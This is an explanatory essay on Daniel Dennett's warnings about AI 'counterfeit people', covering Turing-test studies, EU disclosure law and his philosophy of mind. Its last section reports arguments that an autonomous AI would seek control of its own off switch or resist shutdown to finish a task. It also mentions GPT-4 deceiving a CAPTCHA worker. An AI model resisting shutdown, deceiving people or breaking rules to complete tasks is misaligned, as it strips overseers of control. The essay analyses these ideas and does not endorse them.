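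ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI sells it as an AI, but a user can instruct it to pose as a human being. The counterfeiter could then be the user, the company or both, and Dennett's rule on liability implies both. It is also unclear how much he wanted to forbid. The essay opens with a demand to outlaw the creation of counterfeit people, which John Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, reads as a total ban. But a few paragraphs later Dennett wants companies to make sure that people "can easily tell when conversing with one of their AI products", which assumes that these products will continue to talk to people. The watermarks make more sense if he wanted to ban only AI that isn't labelled as such.

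### Was counterfeiting so bad?

Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, took the danger seriously but disagreed with the essay's history and politics. He doubted that fake money had done society much harm. It mainly harmed the sovereign, who wanted to collect taxes in the same coin he used for his own payments, and when gold and silver were scarce, counterfeits could even help trade. Governments abolished the death penalty for forgery around the time power passed from kings to parliaments. Schliesser suggested that a pluralist society copes with some forgery better than a ruler who insists on full control of the mint.

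Schliesser feared that a frightened public would overreact. A government might end up constantly checking everyone's identity to stop people from mistaking machines for persons, and that could damage the trust it was trying to save. Dennett's plan is open to this objection, because software that inspects every message on every device for a watermark could also search for other things. Schliesser proposed that regulators start taking expert evidence at once and write careful laws.

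He also rejected the premise about democracy, arguing that voters in large societies have never been well informed and that parties, the press, interest groups and government bodies make up for some of what they don't know. He pointed out that much of life still happens in person, including most votes by politicians. These points weaken Dennett's claim that democracy itself is at stake, but less than they first appear to, because those institutions also depend on testimony. A newspaper, for example, can't correct anyone if it can't tell real sources from fake ones.

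In his longer analysis on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher pointed out that Dennett slides from saying that fake money threatens trust to saying that fake people threaten freedom. Danaher also wondered whether educated people, himself included, feared counterfeit people partly because generative AI was eroding their advantage. Several studies had found that it helped less skilled workers most, and in a couple of them highly skilled workers gained little. He conceded that this motive wouldn't make Dennett's other fears unfounded. It also seems a weak explanation of Dennett's own concern, since he was 81, had retired, and told Tufts Now that the threat to jobs was not the most pressing problem.

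Danaher's last point is better. He doubted that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI that resembles a person. A system that chooses which videos someone sees can steer their attention for years without pretending to be anybody, and a ban on impersonation would not cover it. Dennett could have answered that people argue with a person, confide in them and believe them in ways they never would with a list of videos. But that would show only that fake people are one dangerous kind of AI, not that they are the most dangerous artifacts in human history, as he had claimed.

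### Can people still tell?

Dennett wrote in 2023 that it would "soon be next to impossible to tell" human writing from a machine's. Later experiments partly support this. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the standard Turing test on modern language models. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that some models, when told to adopt a particular human personality, fooled the judges more than half of the time. This is better than chance, and means the judges picked those models as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

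UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the conversations lasted five or fifteen minutes, and it discusses the result using Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people". Jones said it was "relatively easy" to prompt the models to behave this way. This matters for Dennett's scheme because the counterfeiter may be a user who writes a good prompt.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used a different method with more than 3,800 human judges. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and each judge saw one human and one machine answer about the same story. Some judges had to pick out the machine's answer and others the human's. The researchers scored the judges on a scale where 0 means they could not tell the two apart.

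| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking out the machine | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking out the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model picking out the machine | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model picking out the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People did better than chance throughout, but much worse against the newer model. GPT-5 itself identified the source far more accurately than they did. A simple statistical model using clues such as punctuation and typing errors could still identify the source about 92% of the time, down from 98% for GPT-4.

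This is encouraging for Dennett's idea of building detectors into devices, because software can detect things that people overlook, even without a watermark. But these were single written answers, and someone who wanted a model to pass as human could tell it to make a few typing errors.

Speech was harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), participants judged recordings of real conversations between people to be human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, and none of the talking systems passed. Experience with AI improved listeners' judgments and mattered more than their demographics. Zhao and colleagues also found that frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers. So people may not remain quite the "sitting ducks" Dennett expected, although the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests that models are improving faster than people's ability to detect them.

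### What the law requires now

The European Union has adopted part of what Dennett asked for. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and synthetic text, images, video and audio must carry a machine-readable mark. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith, adds that the article also covers deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest, but that material from before that date does not have to be marked retroactively.

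EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept the August date for Article 50, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

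Article 50 sets disclosure rules, enforced by fines, that are much milder than what Dennett wanted. It doesn't ban making humanlike AI, impose prison sentences, or require phone and computer makers to install detectors.

Some American states have narrower rules. In 2018, five years before Dennett's essay, California passed a law against using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. In October 2025 its governor signed another law, which requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user could think otherwise.

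## What did Dennett think large language models were, and does this fit his philosophy?

Dennett said much more about what large language models would do to people than about what they are. He described the models most fully in a conversation with the physicist Brian Keating a few weeks before he died. He said they feed on "the scrapings of the Internet" and digest them, though not quite as people would. He thought this made them good at one half of thinking.

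### Fountains and critics

Keating had asked whether a computer could ever come up with a new law of physics. He was thinking of what Einstein called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall feels no gravity, which led Einstein towards general relativity. Keating wondered how a machine that had never felt its stomach drop could have that thought.

Dennett thought a machine could find new laws, because he believed all learning, invention and discovery work by "generate and test". One process produces many candidates, most of them bad, and another discards the bad ones. In natural selection, mutations are the candidates and survival is the test. "We're all cherry pickers," Dennett said. He thought the same thing was happening in his own head and in Keating's, where many possible thoughts were competing and most were discarded before anyone properly thought them.

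Dennett wanted language models to generate ideas, a role he called the fountain, as opposed to the critic. Their habits differ from those of any human thinker, so they might suggest ideas no person would. Chopin could have enjoyed listening to Gershwin, Dennett said, but it would never have occurred to him to write that way. A language model's idea might look daft, but so did many great scientific ideas at first. People would still test the ideas, though he granted that AI systems could do some of the testing too.

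This explains how Dennett could think the models clueless and still find them useful. They have what he called "competence without comprehension". Like a mutation, a model doesn't have to understand what it produces, as long as people who do understand sort through the results.

Dennett didn't think machines would always be limited to this role. When Keating asked him about the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that no algorithm could produce human consciousness, Dennett called it "malarkey". He pointed out that computers use algorithms to play very good chess, even though no practical algorithm guarantees perfect play. Similarly, he said, there is no algorithm for being a perfect mathematician, but there are algorithms for learning a great deal and "doing pretty well".

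But if a mind is a fountain of ideas and a critic working together, a model that tests its own ideas and acts on the results has both parts. Dennett's theory includes no other difference between a clever tool and a colleague. When he told Keating that people should keep AI systems as "smart machines, not artificial colleagues", he was recommending a policy, not claiming that machines could never be more than tools.

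### Neurons that work for a living

Keating also asked whether a language model could reach human level without a body. Dennett replied that every program has a body of sorts, since it needs hardware to run on. He was more interested in how brains differ from that hardware. A digital computer contains billions of identical parts that switch in time with a clock, and programmers rely on knowing exactly what those parts will do. No two of the brain's billions of neurons are exactly alike, and they aren't synchronized.

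Dennett took the next part of his argument from Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies the evolution of the brain. Deacon calls computers parasitic because they get their energy from a plug, and none of their parts has to work to obtain it. As Dennett explained the idea, engineers since Turing have explored only designs that depend on a "nursemaid" to keep the machine running, and this may be the wrong place to look for minds.

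Neurons, by contrast, "are working for a living", Dennett said. A neuron that fails to connect with others dies. No central director assigns jobs in the brain, so when part of it dies, neurons "hungry for work" take over its work. Dennett said digital computers had nothing much like this yet. He also called language models "incredible energy hogs" compared with brains. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) similarly contrasts today's models with the machines Turing imagined, which would have learned in a way inspired by the low-energy human brain.

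Dennett said a digital computer could in principle simulate all of this, though it would take a lot of time and energy. So he was not claiming that silicon can't think, which would have been strange after his decades of arguing with Searle. A computer simulating hungry neurons would still get its power from the wall, so if the simulation would be enough for a mind, being plugged in can't be what rules one out. The important difference would have to be in how the parts compete and reorganise themselves.

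Dennett didn't explain why a neuron's struggle to stay alive should help a person understand a sentence. The contrast between neurons and computers works better as an account of agency than of understanding. In 2019 he had argued that a robot can't make a credible promise because it has too little to lose. A computer that never has to look after itself has nothing to lose, and Dennett wanted computers to stay that way.

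### "Certainly by me"

In October 2023, Tufts Now asked Dennett whether, in the early days of AI, he would have imagined it turning out as it had. He said large language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me", and that many others who worked on AI hadn't expected them either. The speed of the improvement had surprised even some of the developers, he said.

Dennett was admitting how fast the technology had moved. In 2019 he had forecast much slower progress in conversational AI than actually occurred. He didn't say what had misled him, or whether the surprise had made him doubt any part of his theory of mind.

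He was more confident about the danger. He told Tufts Now that "we've known about this for 20 or 30 years", referring to software that copies material from other software with no human involved, and said recent experiments had shown it was already possible. He said he would be grateful to anyone who could prove his warning wrong, but added, "I don't see any flaws in my argument, and it scares me."

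Discussing the fragility of shared knowledge with Prospect in 2017, Dennett admitted that trust was weaker than he had thought. Six years later, he admitted that the quality of the machines had also surprised him. His warning about counterfeit people depends on both the weakness of trust and the quality of the machines.

Dennett could be open about adjusting his views. He told The Freethinker in December 2023 that he and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had argued for decades and had each moved towards the other's position. On AI, he talked about what he had failed to predict rather than what he had got wrong in philosophy.

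### Can a perfect imitation be counterfeit?

The intentional stance works on a good counterfeit person, at least for a while, which is why Dennett feared such systems. But by his own account, a system needs nothing more than that to have beliefs and desires, which raises an obvious question about what makes it counterfeit.

One commenter on Daily Nous thought Dennett hadn't left himself "much principled ground to stand on" if a reader of his earlier work found it useful to treat the fakes as real. Another wrote that Dennett had used the same criterion for forty years and now owed people a new one for telling real systems from counterfeit ones. The philosopher Tim Sommers also made this objection.

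*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, a 2023 blog post by Noetic Engines, draws on Dennett's own attack on philosophical zombies. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is observably identical to a conscious person but has no consciousness. Dennett thought the idea made no sense, because such a being would lack nothing that a conscious person has. The blogger gave Dennett's arguments about zombies and counterfeit people to Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, and asked for a comment. Its answer was that an AI matching people in conversation, emotion, creativity and relationships would have as good a claim to an inner life as they do.

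A remark Dennett made about wine seems to make his position harder to defend. In a passage that Murphy (2025) quotes, he wrote that a perfect imitation of "Chateau Plonque", if experts can't tell the difference, is "exactly as good a wine as the real thing, counterfeit though it is."

The best reply appeared in the Daily Nous thread, and Sommers credits it to the philosopher David Wallace. Dennett was worried about counterfeit *people*, not counterfeit *intentional systems* (things whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts), and he had never equated the two. A thermostat is an intentional system to a tiny degree, because we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room warm. A longer comment in the thread placed ChatGPT somewhere above the thermostat, because treating it as a rational agent helps for a while but "gives out pretty quickly".

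Dennett's own work supports this reply. In *Conditions of Personhood*, a 1976 essay, he listed six conditions for being a person, and being an intentional system satisfies only three of them. A person must also be able to treat others as having minds, use language, and be conscious of itself in a special way. In 2024 he similarly told Keating that trees and octopuses do things for reasons without understanding them, but people give reasons to themselves and to each other, and argue about them. That is why society lets adults "run free", but not lions or small children.

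A thing can be counterfeit without lacking any magic ingredient. A forged twenty-dollar bill could match a real one down to the last fibre and would still be a forgery, because the government didn't issue it. Dennett made the same point about the wine, which he called just as good but still counterfeit. A chatbot that poses as a worried mother in Ohio is a fake in this sense, whatever is going on inside it, because people wrongly assume they are dealing with somebody who could be ashamed of lying or whom they could sue.

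This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Dennett's own wording had made the charge easy to bring. In the *Atlantic* essay, as Schliesser quotes it, he described treating something as a person as "adopting what I have called the 'intentional stance'". This conflates two things that Wallace's reply distinguishes.

### How much does conversation prove?

The zombie objection concerns what is inside the machine, so it needs a separate answer. A philosophical zombie matches a person in everything except consciousness, throughout its life. The language models of 2023 matched people only in fairly short stretches of text, and Dennett could deny that this was enough.

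But Dennett couldn't deny that behaviour counts as evidence. In *Turing's Brainchild*, his late essay for the Santa Fe Institute's press, he defended Turing against the complaint that the Turing test measures only behaviour. He thought the test was "just scientific". Whatever thinking is, he wrote, people should be able to observe it "unmistakably if indirectly through its objective effects in the world".

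The essay's bibliography includes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, the source of the law about measures and targets that Dennett cites in his memoir. The law suggests how Dennett could keep judging minds by what they do but require more than conversation. Turing assumed that a machine could talk like a person only if it could do much of what a person does. Developers have since trained models on vast amounts of human writing to produce more of the same. Because talking like a person is now the target, it is weaker evidence that a machine can do the other things a person does.

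Dennett also still applied the intentional stance to machines. In the podcast episode *Prof. Daniel Dennett* (Machine Learning Street Talk, June 2023), he and the host, Tim Scarfe, spent about a quarter of an hour on the stance and on his old fable of the two black boxes. In the fable, a wire connects a box with two buttons to a box with three lights. One button always makes the red light flash and the other always makes the green one flash, although the signal in the wire is different each time. Scientists trace every signal through the circuits and still can't see what the red flashes have in common.

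The builders then explain that each box holds a large store of facts. One button sends a sentence that is true according to the first box's store, and the other sends a false one. The second box translates the sentence, checks it against its own store, and flashes red for true, green for false, and amber for gibberish. Neither box is anything like a person, but nobody can explain the pattern without talking about truth and meaning. Dennett was willing to describe machines in those terms, so he couldn't dismiss a chatbot's sentences as meaningless.

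He also could not separate real people from fakes by saying that machines have no consciousness at all. In his interview with The Freethinker, he discussed integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts combine information. He had signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, but he thought some critics had a bad reason for rejecting it, which was that it would grant some consciousness to machines. "But I say that machines can be a little bit conscious!" he said.

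Dennett meant that consciousness is a mixture of many abilities, which different creatures have in different amounts, and not "a single pearl of wonderfulness". He was willing to call bacteria conscious, though not stones. He was talking about very simple reactive things and didn't mention ChatGPT, so the remark doesn't show he thought language models had feelings. But it does mean he could count a chatbot as slightly conscious and still call it a counterfeit person. The Noetic Engines blogger, after exchanging emails with Dennett, also concluded that his position allowed for conscious things that aren't persons.

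Dennett didn't settle what people would owe to such a thing. The blogger thought the question urgent. Dennett wrote "Yes, these are dangerous times" at the end of their exchange.

### The off switch

Dennett also objected to AI that doesn't pretend to be anyone. In September 2023 he spoke in Santa Fe at the Dent conference, which announced his talk with the question "Are our thinking tools controlling us, or are we still controlling them?" (Dent, 2023). He told Tufts Now that the whole point of a talk he had just given in Santa Fe was to "scare the bejesus out of them".

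Dennett told Keating that people should keep AI systems as tools because the systems would be dangerous if given the autonomy they could have. When Keating asked how anyone would enforce that, Dennett said people should keep the machines "parasitical", so that they never have to fend for themselves and people can always unplug them.

Then Dennett asked Keating to imagine learning that some person or institution had Keating's on-off switch, and asked what would become one of his highest priorities. Keating suggested his own welfare. Dennett's more specific answer was getting control of the switch. He said an AI as autonomous as a person would want the same, and if it was that smart it would be "pretty good at it". He added that AI agents would be natural psychopaths because they are "sort of immortal". He had explained the link in 2019, when he said that punishment means little to a robot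 if someone has kept a copy of its software.

People who fear an AI takeover argue in much the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off. The task alone gives it that reason, even if it has no love of life. Dennett's version relies on what a person would want, and people want to live because evolution made them that way. In 2017, Dennett had advised engineers to leave out the drive to exist. That would be enough if his version were the whole story, but if Russell is right, a machine without that drive could still resist its owner in order to finish a job.

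This argument is odd coming from Dennett. He had called the singularity an urban legend in 2015, and around the time he spoke to Keating, he answered "Yawn!" when The Spectator asked about machines taking over.

The two positions don't contradict each other. He told Keating what would happen *if* people built autonomous agents, and he had always granted that they could. He was bored by the prediction that a conscious superintelligence was on its way, which he thought took attention from a danger that was already here. He could consistently hold that autonomous agents would be terrible, that nobody had to build them, and that other dangers were more urgent.

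But Dennett's yawn at the takeover scenario depended on such agents being a long way off, and he had just admitted that he hadn't seen language models coming. He also told Keating that GPT-4's deception of a worker over a CAPTCHA already showed "inklings" of the off-switch problem. If he believed that, he should have taken the takeover scenario more seriously.

Dennett's safeguard of keeping a machine dependent on its plug also has a problem. It helps if one owner controls the plug, but it doesn't stop software that spreads because people keep copying it. Viruses are parasites with no energy supply of their own, yet nobody can unplug them. Dennett had warned Tufts Now of this danger, saying that people were about to create "mind viruses" that would destroy civilisation. The safeguard also helps less if people come to depend on the machine too much to switch it off, as he had feared since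 2015.

By 2026 people routinely gave AI agents long tasks to do on their own, which makes the line between tools and colleagues seem harder to maintain than Dennett hoped. Such an agent could break rules to finish its task without caring whether anyone switches it off afterwards.
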